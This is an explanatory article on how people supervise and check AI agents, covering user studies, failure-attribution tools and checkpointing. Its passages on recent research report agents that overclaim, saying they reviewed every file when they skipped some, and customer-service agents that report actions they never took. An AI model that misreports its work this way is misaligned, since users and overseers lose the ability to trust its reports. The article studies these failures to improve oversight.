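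Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. A new user who approves each action can reject a bad one at the prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work, watches it and steps in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also be better at noticing early signs of trouble.

But experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility and found that people interrupt more often as tasks become more complex. The comparison by experience doesn't separate easy tasks from hard ones, so both explanations could be partly right. People who keep using Claude Code for hundreds of sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

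An interruption doesn't always mean that the agent has made a mistake, and a low interruption rate doesn't prove that its work is correct. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% because the user's requirements had changed. In 7%, the user had already received enough help to continue alone.

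The figures come almost entirely from software work, where people can often test a result by running it. Anthropic warns that the shift from approving to monitoring may be slower in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. The data also predate Anthropic's switch to auto mode as the default. Many new users now start without approving each action, so they may now interrupt more often than the February figures suggest.

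## Checking the result and the record of a run

Pausing a run only helps someone who is watching it. Eight of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI wanted to leave the agents working, do something else and review the result later. A user who does this comes back to a short answer and a long trace. They have perhaps a few minutes to check both, because a check that takes longer than doing the task by hand defeats the purpose of using an agent.

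*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people in this position find errors. All the participants worked for a large technology firm and knew something about agents, so the general public may do worse.

### What people missed in the aquarium task

In the first study, the Magentic-UI session with the pizza, recipe and aquarium tasks, the researchers checked each completed task by hand. One of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium answers were wrong. Participants could correct the agents and try again, so these are the combined errors of the person and the software. The scoring was generous, because the researchers accepted the agents' default choices unless the participant had asked for something else.

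The aquarium question was how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets for four visits. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

Other assumptions were just as easy to miss. The aquarium charged different prices on different days. Of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one weekend prices only. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although the aquarium has a separate price for residents. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because Magentic-UI had asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

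In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent never scrolled down to the site's appetizer section, although the heading was visible on the page.

Four participants concentrated on the final answer, and four looked further only when something in the output seemed unlikely. The second approach would catch an implausible saving of $5,000, but not one that is $20 too high because of a guessed ticket price.

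Because so many participants had complained about wordiness, the researchers next tried shorter summaries.

### Flowcharts, citations and lists of requirements

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A cited answer explained the result in a short text, with links from names and actions to screenshots.
- A specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, each with a checked or unchecked box, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

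Twelve people took part, eight of them from the first study. They used each summary to review three finished tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, and could open the full trace at any time. One task was to find gyms near a New York park with fitness classes before 7 a.m. Participants judged whether the answer was correct or chose "insufficient information".

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
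|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 judgments out of 23. Each summary had its own set of tasks, so the errors shown with the flowchart may have been harder to find. The scoring also differed, because "insufficient information" counted as correct for both wrong answers shown with citations but for only one of the two shown with each of the other summaries. The study is therefore weak evidence that requirement lists work better, but it is a reason to test them further. Requirement lists also took more than two minutes longer per task.

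Participants particularly liked the lists of assumptions. One ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other summaries gave an impression of confidence "when there really wasn't any".

### How a reasonable process makes a wrong answer convincing

Six of the 12 participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed sensible. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Another accepted the answer because the agent had started by visiting the right website and its staff directory.

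A summary of the process leaves out the details where many errors occur. For the aquarium task, it might read, "Open the aquarium's website, find the prices, multiply by four visits and subtract the cost of the passes." The summary would be the same whether the agent read the youth price or guessed it. The user recognizes the method they would have used and takes that as evidence that the agent carried it out properly.

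Suppose that half of an agent's answers are right, and that the process looks reasonable for 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones. These figures are invented. After seeing a reasonable process, the user should put the chance that the answer is right at

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.85} \approx 0.53,$$

which is hardly more than before.

A larger experiment partly supports this explanation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked five groups of 25 high school graduates to judge AI answers to difficult science and math problems. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw the model's reasoning accepted 75% of the right answers, while people who saw only the answer accepted 60%. But both groups accepted 54% of the wrong answers, so the reasoning didn't make people more gullible overall,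 although the paper's summary suggests it did.

The danger was greater when participants found the reasoning helpful. They accepted 87% of those answers and judged only 56% correctly, whereas they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly when they didn't find it helpful. Participants accepted wrong answers least often, 47% of the time, when they saw arguments both for and against each answer. A user could ask an agent to argue against its own result, though this experiment didn't test agents that use tools.

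Understanding a process can also make people feel sure of its result. In *ReTrace* (2025), a study of visual displays for model reasoning, one participant said that confidence "comes from understanding how it got this result." The questions were easy and participants judged 89% to 94% of the answers correctly, so the confidence was mostly justified. Such confidence is less justified when the error is in a detail that the display leaves out.

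But people also need to see the process to find errors. One participant in the comparison of summaries correctly rejected a list of family hikes because the agent had never read the reviews to see whether the reviewers had children. Some participants became disoriented when using the specification, which contained the least information about the order of events. One described the context as "very torn apart". Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. The order of events also helps a user see which later steps depend on an early mistake.

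The process is therefore useful for spotting a missing step, but it can't show that the agent performed the other steps correctly.

### A display that combines the list and the trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a display that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots in the trace. A green check mark meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark that the result was unknown, and a red X that the evidence contradicted it. The researchers again prepared these marks by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as complete got a green check mark.

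Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with this display and four with one much like the original Magentic-UI. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per task.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
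| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The counts of wrong answers caught and right answers accepted follow from the study's published averages. By these counts, people caught no more errors with the new display than with the original. They made two more correct judgments, but only because they accepted right answers that people had rejected with the original display.

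The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the original display, people felt less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so doubt was a useful warning. With the new display, they felt about equally sure either way. The researchers suggest that the green check marks may have contributed. One participant complained that a check mark made the system seem "100% confident".

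All these differences are uncertain because there were so few participants. The researchers report them as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For accuracy, $g$ was 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new display could have made people's judgments moderately less accurate or much more accurate.

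A rough calculation in percentage points shows why the interval is so wide. If the judgments were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.73 \times 0.27}{48} + \frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{48}} \approx 0.09.$$

The observed gain of 4 points would then have a margin of about 17 points either way, or a range from −13 to 21. This is a rough estimate, because each person made eight judgments and those judgments weren't fully independent.

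The interval for the time needed to catch errors (−1.54 to 0.12) includes zero, so the gain in speed could be due to chance. The interval for confidence in wrong answers (0.01 to 1.88) only just excludes zero and is based on 11 judgments with each display. Both comparisons also include only people who answered in a particular way, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks and participants.

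Free access to the web may have hidden a real difference, because many participants did the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. Outside the study, people might rely more on the display, whether or not its check marks are right.

### A checking procedure

These results suggest five steps for checking a finished run. Nobody has tested the steps together, and each rests on different evidence. The aquarium question shows how they work.

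**List the requirements.** The answer must cover four visits within a year, use the aquarium's own prices and include a pass that admits everyone who would otherwise need a ticket. According to the Seattle Aquarium, children aged three and under get in free, so the family needs three tickets per visit. If an adult ticket costs $A$, a youth ticket $Y$ and the pass $M$, and prices are the same on every visit, the saving is

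$$S = 4(2A + Y) - M.$$

A youth price that is $5 too high makes the saving $20 too high. The same error in the adult price adds $40, because the family buys eight adult tickets. If the agent charges for the two-year-old, it adds four tickets the family doesn't need.

The comparison of summaries gives some support for requirement lists, but people caught no more errors with the combined display. In both studies the researchers wrote the lists. Users should write their own before reading the trace, so that they don't adopt a mistake the agent has already made, though this advice is an inference.

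A user can **list the agent's assumptions**. For the aquarium, these include the days of the visits, the family's state of residence, the type of pass and any estimated price. Participants liked seeing assumptions, and two used them to find errors, but no study has tested their effect separately.

The agent's own list may be incomplete. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested research agents on requests that lacked key information. Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and answered anyway.

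A website's layout can offer a clue to what the agent assumed. On the aquarium's site, visitors must tick a box to claim residency, and Magentic-UI consistently assumed that the family were not residents. The Seattle Children's Museum lists all its prices on one page, and Magentic-UI assumed there that the family were residents. It therefore makes sense to look for options behind a box or menu that the agent didn't open, although this is also an inference.

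The user should check the prices at the original source by opening the aquarium's ticket page, choosing a likely date and reading the adult and youth prices. The Seattle Aquarium says ticket prices can change with the date and time of a visit, while membership prices stay the same. A user who hasn't chosen dates can calculate the saving for the cheapest and most expensive days.

This step has the best experimental support. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check details that an AI system had taken from science articles. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three relevant passages from it, and a third had only an AI explanation of the detail. The group averages imply that people accepted about 26% of the wrong details with the article, 19% with the passages and 60% with the explanation. Average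 confidence was almost the same in all three groups.

People took 33 seconds per answer with passages and 46 with full articles, but those with the full article tended to be more accurate on answers that combined several facts. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI explanations because the researchers had told the model to justify each answer, and the people who read its explanations couldn't open the article.

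**Users can check for information the agent didn't find.** In the aquarium trace, the user can search for words such as "estimated", "assumed" and "unavailable", then check that the youth price appears in a screenshot. If the task covers a list of items, the user can count them. The guessed price and the unread recipe section show why these checks could help, but no experiment has measured how many errors they catch.

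Recent agents often don't disclose that they skipped part of a review. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Requiring agents to delegate to helpers increased the number of files they covered, but most reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

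**The user can compare the changes the agent claims to have made with the actual ones.** Answering the aquarium question shouldn't change anything outside the system. If the user also asked the agent to buy the passes, they can check the order history on the aquarium's website, because the agent's log isn't enough, as the pizza order shows.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared what customer-service agents told customers with the records in the company's database. In almost half of the failed airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed to have completed an action that it hadn't. The figure was 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the system's state independently. The telecom tasks differed in other ways too, so independent checking may not explain the whole gap.

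Asking another model to review the transcript was a poor substitute. No AI judge scored above 0.65 at detecting these false claims, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because the judges tended to accept confident closing messages as true.

The full procedure could take longer than the roughly four minutes participants spent on each answer in the last Magentic-UI study. Someone in a hurry could first check the facts that affect the answer most and that the agent was least likely to have read directly. In the aquarium task, that means checking the adult price and any estimated youth price on the aquarium's own website.

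### Seeing what an agent changed on a computer

It is harder to compare what an agent says it changed with what it actually changed when it has installed software or edited system settings. Peng and Li (2026) studied this problem in *What Did It Actually Do?*, using OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands, manage files and install add-ons called skills. They interviewed 16 people, from nontechnical users to experts who had deployed such agents. Many couldn't tell what an agent might have changed, or whether uninstalling it would remove everything. They wanted a way to check afterward as well as warnings beforehand.

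Peng and Li designed a mock-up called AgentTrace, which has five views of a finished run:

- a timeline of the agent's actions
- the files, accounts, websites and other resources it touched
- the permissions under which it acted
- the instruction or other input that led to each action
- the changes that remain after the task

The last view separates lasting changes from temporary ones. A user needs to follow up on a background program that an agent leaves running, but usually not on a file that it downloads and then deletes.

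Twelve other people tested AgentTrace against a chat-style summary with a simplified log. The three scenarios were getting a Python project to run, installing a skill and automating a local service. Participants answered 84.7% of factual questions about the run correctly with AgentTrace, compared with 61.3% with the summary. They also found an average of 3.8 of the five risky actions, compared with 2.1, and their cleanup plans scored 3.4 out of 4, compared with 1.6. With AgentTrace, they more often named the settings, programs or scheduled tasks they would check, whereas with the summary they often suggested something vague, such as uninstalling the agent.

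Confidence in judging whether the agent had acted safely also rose, from 3.1 to 5.4 out of seven. Unlike in the Magentic-UI study, accuracy rose too. This may be because the questions were different. A complete record can show whether an agent changed a settings file, but not whether the aquarium price it used is right for a particular family.

The gains may be smaller in real use. Each participant saw the same three scenarios with both displays, so they could remember details from the first, although the researchers varied the order. The mock-up also used prepared records and highlighted the kinds of changes the questions covered. A working version would have to detect those changes itself. Until such tools are common, a user can check for some of these changes by looking at recently modified files, installed programs, scheduled tasks, sent messages and order histories.

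## Using software to locate the faulty step

A user who knows that a result is wrong still has to find where the run went wrong. This is slow even for specialists. Annotators spent an average of 20 to 24 minutes on each failed run that Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) collected for *AgentRx*. Several research groups have tried to automate failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and the step that caused a run to fail.

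### The decisive error

A failed run often contains several mistakes. In 44 failed Magentic-One runs, Barke and colleagues counted 295, or almost seven per run. Researchers therefore need a rule for choosing which one to blame, and most use the one in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Under this rule, a mistake is decisive if the run would have succeeded with that mistake corrected, the earlier steps unchanged and the later steps following from the correction. If several mistakes are decisive, the earliest counts as the cause.

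In symbols, let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ corrected. The mistake is decisive if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0.$$

In this invented run, a user asks for the last Sunday train to a nearby city and its fare. The correct departure time is 10:10 p.m.

1. The Orchestrator asks the Web Surfer for the timetable but misspells the name of the station.
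2. The Web Surfer gets no results, corrects the spelling and opens the timetable.
3. The Web Surfer reads the Saturday column and reports a departure at 11:40 p.m.
4. The Coder adds the 35-minute journey and gets an arrival time of 12:15 a.m.
5. The Web Surfer looks up the fare for the 11:40, and the booking page finds no such train.
6. The Orchestrator tells the user that the last train leaves at 11:40 and is sold out.

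The first error is the misspelling, but correcting it would not have changed the result because the Web Surfer recovered from it. The failure becomes visible at step 5, on the booking page. The decisive error is at step 3, because reading the Sunday column would have led to the right train and fare. Going back to the timetable at step 5 could also have corrected the result, but step 3 comes first.

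To apply the rule, annotators have to judge what would probably have happened after a correction, and they don't always agree. If step 3 had been corrected, for example, the agents might have made some other mistake. Barke and colleagues look for the first failure from which the agents never recover. In one Magentic-One run, they rejected the step that Zhang and colleagues had marked, because the Orchestrator had recovered by switching from the Web Surfer to the File Surfer. They instead blamed a file path that an agent invented later.

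### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues also built the first benchmark for this task, called Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs on questions from GAIA and a similar collection. Of these, 126 come from teams that an algorithm assembled for a particular question, and 58 come from Magentic-One. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours recording the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason for each failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until they agreed.

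The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it labels a mistake. In binary search, it labels one half of the log as containing the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step is left.

On the Magentic-One logs, the model got these results without knowing the correct answer to the question, which is an end user's usual position:

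| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 36.2% | 6.9% |
| Random guessing | 12.0% | 4.2% |

Naming the agent at fault is easier than naming the faulty step, partly because there are only a few agents to choose from. It is also less useful, because knowing that the Web Surfer made a mistake doesn't narrow the search much in a log where it acted dozens of times.

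The methods also fail in different ways. A model that reads the whole log can compare the agents' behavior but tends to lose track of details. A model that stops at the first mistake can settle on one that did no harm, such as the misspelled station. In the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy in identifying the faulty step. They did better when an approximate location was enough. On the Magentic-One logs, the all-at-once method came within five steps of the decisive error 43% of the time.

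### Checking the log against rules

AgentRx, from Microsoft, gives the model evidence to work with as well as the log. It has four stages:

1. The software converts the log into a standard format.
2. A language model writes rules that the run should obey, using the descriptions of the tools, any written policy and the steps so far. Each rule has a condition for when it applies.
3. The software checks each rule at the steps where it applies. Ordinary code checks rules about things like counts and required fields, and a language model checks rules about meaning. Every violation goes into a list with its evidence.
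4. Another call to a language model takes the list, the log and a checklist of nine kinds of failure. It picks the first step whose violations are enough to explain why the run failed, but it can overrule the list.

In one example, an agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a rule that counted the options in the tool's output, and the count wasn't 11. A similar rule could have caught the skipped rows in the pool example.

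Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx with GPT-5 on 170 failed runs. The table compares it with the same model reading the log without the added evidence:

| Type of run | Right step, model alone | Right step, AgentRx |
|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service (39 runs) | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud-service incidents (42 runs) | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One (44 runs) | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed runs from earlier collections (45 runs) | 51.9% | 61.5% |

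The AgentRx figures are for the setting that worked best on each group, so they somewhat overstate how well it performs. On the cloud incidents, the best setting used only the checklist, without the list of violations. Those runs were also very short (a median of three steps), which explains the high scores. On Magentic-One, the gain is about two more runs out of 44.

On average, AgentRx improved on an adapted version of the Who&When method by 75% in relative terms at finding the faulty step. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, which announced an earlier version tested on 115 runs, reports a gain of 23.6 percentage points over simpler prompts. Diagnosing a run cost about $0.18 when AgentRx wrote all its rules at once, and $0.05 with the model alone.

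Software can correctly detect a violation but still misidentify the faulty step. In one Magentic-One run, the Orchestrator treated a PDF as downloaded when it wasn't, and planned the rest of the work around it. AgentRx focused on a much later consequence of that mistake, when a safety filter blocked the agents at step 51.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference*, apply a similar idea to platforms such as Dify and n8n, where people build agent systems by connecting boxes on a screen. Their tool, FlowFixer, gives each box a suspicion score that rises with the share of rules the box breaks. Boxes near the start score higher because their mistakes can affect everything after them. People who build their own workflows could act on this score because they can edit the boxes.

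### Comparing failed and successful runs

Another approach is to look for actions that are common in failed runs and rare in successful ones. Programmers call this spectrum analysis and have long used it on ordinary software. FAMAS, a 2025 system cited in *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026), applies it to teams of agents.

The software runs the same task many times, sorts the runs into failures and successes, and lists the actions in each. It then gives every action a suspicion score. A common formula in software testing is

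$$\text{score} = \frac{f}{\sqrt{F \times (f + s)}},$$

where $F$ is the number of failed runs, $f$ is the number of failed runs that contain the action, and $s$ is the number of successful runs that contain it.

Suppose the agents look up the Sunday train ten times and fail four times. The Web Surfer reads the timetable from a screenshot in all four failures and one success, and from the page's text in the other five runs. Reading the screenshot scores $4/\sqrt{4 \times 5} \approx 0.89$. Opening the booking page, which happens in all ten runs, scores $4/\sqrt{4 \times 10} \approx 0.63$, so the screenshot is the better place to look.

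This method doesn't rely on a model to judge each step, but it suits developers better than end users. A user usually has only one run, and even with ten, they couldn't sort the failures from the successes without knowing the correct answer. Repeating a task that sends emails or buys tickets would also do harm. And an action can score highly without causing the mistake, because it tends to occur alongside it.

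### Tracing a wrong result backward

Most steps in a trace have no influence on the final answer, so dependency methods identify which steps affected which others and then follow those links.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to mark every step that looks slightly wrong. The model then links an earlier step to a later one only if the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one to happen. In the train run, the misread column is linked to the failed fare search, but the misspelled station is not linked to the misread column, because the Web Surfer would have opened the same timetable even without the misspelling.

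The model picks a suspect from the resulting graph and examines the steps linked to it. For each candidate step, it predicts the final answer the run would have given if everything up to that point had been corrected. Software measures how much closer each added correction brings the prediction to the right answer, and a final call to the model chooses among the steps that helped. The method requires the right answer to be known, and because the agents don't run again, the result depends on how accurate the model's predictions are.

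In one case, the agents had to find a missing character in a program written in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. At step 8, the Web Surfer returned incomplete definitions, and at step 9 the Orchestrator passed them on without checking. At step 12, another agent made up a solution from them. According to DCFA, correcting step 8 or 9 would have helped but not rescued the run. It identified step 12 as the faulty step, whereas a user who stopped at the first visible mistake would have blamed the web search.

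*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) links steps by fixed rules instead of a model's judgment. The rules use handoffs and distinctive numbers, names or phrases that appear in more than one step. In a longer version of the train run, "11:40" could connect the answer to the fare search and the timetable. The software starts with the agent that gave the final answer and keeps all of its steps. It then finds the agent that last handed over work, traces how that agent produced the material, and adds the steps that supplied it with instructions or data. Finally, a language model reads the selected steps in detail, with a brief overview of the rest, and identifies the decisive one.

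This reduces the work of searching, but the model can choose only from the steps the software selected. Repeated numbers also don't help when the mistake is an omission. The two missing pool prices don't appear in any later step, so only the handoffs could lead back to the point where they disappeared.

### Current accuracy

Luo and colleagues reran ten earlier methods alongside their own in November 2026, using recent models. They also used LongRCA, a newer collection of 1,140 much longer runs. The table shows the best score by any method they tested, which isn't always CoLFA:

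| Test runs | Average length | Correct answer supplied? | Best score, agent | Best score, exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, assembled teams | 9 steps | Yes | 71.4% | 54.8% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | 52 steps | Yes | 67.2% | 36.2% |
| LongRCA | 156 steps | No | 54.2% | 23.6% |

The LongRCA row is closest to what an end user with a long trace could expect. The best method there found the exact faulty step in just under one run in four, while a model asked to read the whole trace at once found it in about one in a hundred.

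A stronger model alone doesn't solve the problem. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the all-at-once method found the exact step in 2 of the 58 Magentic-One logs, about the same share as with GPT-4o in 2025. A method that repeatedly proposes and checks candidate steps found it in 21 of the logs with the same Claude model.

Models trained for attribution have higher scores. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, report 63.3% for the step and 81.0% for the agent on TracerTraj. But software labeled those runs, partly by inserting errors, and inserted errors can be easier to find than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found an extreme case in Who&When Pro, a large benchmark whose builders insert one error into each successful run. In one group of runs, the agent's reasoning stopped after the inserted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the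 time.

### When more than one step could be to blame

All these scores count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that this is often unfair because several steps can reasonably share the blame. For example, one analyst may fault an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another considers that a sensible way to begin.

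Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the marked steps, 16.2% were chosen by all three experts, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by only one. The researchers ranked the steps by how many experts had marked them, then asked each language model for its diagnosis three times and ranked its choices the same way.

They scored the match between the two rankings from 0 to 1, with more weight on the top positions. On Magentic-One runs, the best single model scored 0.44 and random guessing scored 0.13. On shorter runs, the best single model scored 0.79 and random guessing scored 0.31. Combining three different models raised the score to 0.50 on Magentic-One runs and 0.82 on the shorter ones. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are.

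That conclusion is only partly justified. The experts disagreed partly because their instructions didn't ask them to choose a single earliest cause. In the train run, one expert might mark steps 3 and 5 and another only step 3. They would disagree about step 5 but could still agree on the decisive error. The ranking score also doesn't measure accuracy, so a score of 0.44 doesn't show that a model can find the earliest decisive step.

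The two kinds of score also serve different purposes. A developer comparing methods needs one label per run, so that everyone counts successes in the same way. A user fixing one run can easily check three suspected steps, so the right one doesn't have to be first on the list. Some newer work allows more than one answer. *RecordRoute* (2026) accepts any of several agents or steps when the labels permit it, and *SIRCA* (2026) produces a set of causes and needs an extra stage to reduce them to one for older benchmarks. A more direct way to settle which step is at fault is to change the suspected step and see what happens, as *DoVer* does.

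### When part of the trace is missing

Identifying the agent at fault is much harder if the log doesn't show which agent wrote each message. When Nian and colleagues removed the agents' names from Who&When logs, the all-at-once method's accuracy at naming the agent at fault fell from 54.3% to 4.2%, and the other two methods never named the right one. A log can lack these names when someone has copied agents' messages into an email or report, or when a company has removed details for privacy.

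One remedy is to hide a signature in the text as the agents write it. Each agent has a secret key, which makes some words slightly more likely and others slightly less. An auditor who has all the keys moves a window along the finished text, compares each stretch with every key, and marks a boundary where the best match changes. In tests with four to six agents, this assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent.

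With the recovered names, the three methods identified the responsible agent in 22% to 24% of the logs. They almost never did so without names, but this is less than two-thirds as often as with the original names. Someone also has to install the signatures before the run, and heavy rewriting gradually erases them.

The signatures show which agent wrote a piece of text, but they can't restore missing evidence. If the user has only the Orchestrator's final message about the train, every word carries the Orchestrator's signature, and nothing in the message could show that the Web Surfer read the wrong column. To find that out, the user needs the screenshot or the text of the timetable.

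### What an end user could gain

For an end user, the most useful output would be a short ranked list of steps to check, with a reason for each. For the train run, the list might put the misread column first, with the screenshot beside the reported time, and the ignored booking error second. The user could confirm the misreading in a few seconds without reading the rest of the trace.

On long runs, the list would often be wrong. At best, CoLFA came within five steps of the labeled error in 36% of LongRCA runs. In a run of average length, a user who read the 11 steps centered on its suggestion would cover about 7% of the trace and find the labeled error roughly one time in three. Otherwise, they would find a plausible reason to blame the wrong step. The user should therefore check the evidence for each suspect before changing anything.

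These tests also include only failed runs, and the software usually assumes that something went wrong. A user who only suspects a problem could give it a correct run and get back a convincing account of a mistake that never happened. AgentRx reduces this risk by letting its model answer "inconclusive". Telling the software what the user has already verified, such as the real departure time, may also help. In the original Who&When tests on short logs, the step-by-step method found the right step 25.5% of the time when it was given the correct answer to the task and 15.3% of the time when it wasn't.

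None of these papers reports a test with end users. They measure agreement with labels, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet checked whether CoLFA's diagnoses lead to successful repairs. The XAGEN researchers tested their judging model in a small user trial but didn't measure whether people's corrections were right.

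## Saving checkpoints and returning to them

A user who suspects that the Web Surfer read the Saturday column of the train timetable can test this by going back to just before that step, telling the Web Surfer to read the Sunday column and letting the agents continue. The agents don't have to repeat the earlier steps. The software must have saved a checkpoint before the misreading, and how well the test works depends on what the checkpoint contains.

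### What a checkpoint can contain

A running agent system has four kinds of state, and software can restore some of them much better than others:

| Part of the state | Example | How well software can restore it |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | The messages and each model's context | Exactly, because it is text |
| Each agent's internal state | The page open in the Web Surfer's browser | Closely, if the developer wrote code to save it |
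| Files and running programs | The Coder's script and a program it started | Very closely, if the agents work in an isolated environment that the software can copy |
| The outside world | A ticket order or a sent email | Only through whatever undo the service offers, and sometimes not at all |

Zhai and colleagues point out that software can always return an agent's context to an earlier point by cutting off the later text. It can undo the agent's effects on the outside world only for certain kinds of action. The time and computing power used on the abandoned steps are lost either way.

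Restoring only part of an earlier state can cause new errors. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes records in an online database and writes a report of the changes on the user's computer. If the software restores only the local files, the report disappears but the database stays changed. Restoring only the conversation to a point before a purchase leaves the agent with no record of the purchase, so it may buy the same thing again.

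### How AGDebugger resets a team

AGDebugger, which Epperson and colleagues built for developers, covers the first two kinds of state. It works as follows:

1. Before the agents process each new message, AGDebugger runs a save function in every agent and stores the results as a checkpoint.
2. The user chooses an earlier message and either edits it or leaves it as it was.
3. AGDebugger finds the checkpoint from just before that message and runs a load function in every agent.
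4. It opens a new session, which is a branch of the run. The branch shares all the earlier messages and checkpoints with the original, and anything new goes only into the branch.
5. When the user resumes, AGDebugger puts the chosen message back in the queue and the agents continue from there.

A user can resend the same message to see whether the result changes, or edit it first to see what the team would have done if, for example, the Orchestrator had told the Web Surfer to sort the Yankees table by walks.

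Returning to a checkpoint requires restoring the agents' states as well as deleting the later messages from the transcript. Otherwise, the Web Surfer's browser would still be on whatever page it had reached. Each agent's developer therefore writes the functions that save and load the agent's state, and decides how much to store. The Web Surfer saves details such as its web address and scroll position, while the Executor has almost nothing to save.

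Epperson and colleagues call this a "good enough" policy. A web page may be running its own programs, and the website keeps records on its own servers. Copying all of that would be cumbersome and probably impossible, so AGDebugger returns the browser to roughly the right place and relies on the agents to look at the page again. For the train timetable, this works well if the web address includes the date. If the agent chose Sunday from a menu that doesn't change the address, the page may reload with today's trains.

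Browsers vary in what they restore. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, closed and reopened tabs containing unfinished drafts. In one setup, the browser recovered the text from a plain text box but not from a rich-text editor.

After a few resets, the user has several versions of the same run. AGDebugger's overview draws each message as a rectangle in a vertical column, with the newest at the bottom. Every reset adds a column. A dash marks where the new branch begins, and the shared earlier messages appear in a fainter shade. The columns line up, so the user can quickly see whether, for example, a different agent acted after an edit. The colors can show each message's type, sender or recipient, and clicking a rectangle opens the full message.

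On benchmark tasks, the overview also marks each branch with a check mark or an X to show whether its answer is right. With a real question, an end user would have to verify each branch's answer themselves.

### How much work a checkpoint saves

Suppose a run takes 90 messages, like the one about presidents' birthplaces, and the fault is at message 70. The user tries five corrections, and each new attempt also ends at message 90. Starting again every time costs

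$$5 \times 90 = 450 \text{ messages}.$$

Starting from a checkpoint just before message 70 costs

$$5 \times (90 - 70 + 1) = 105 \text{ messages},$$

which is 77% less.

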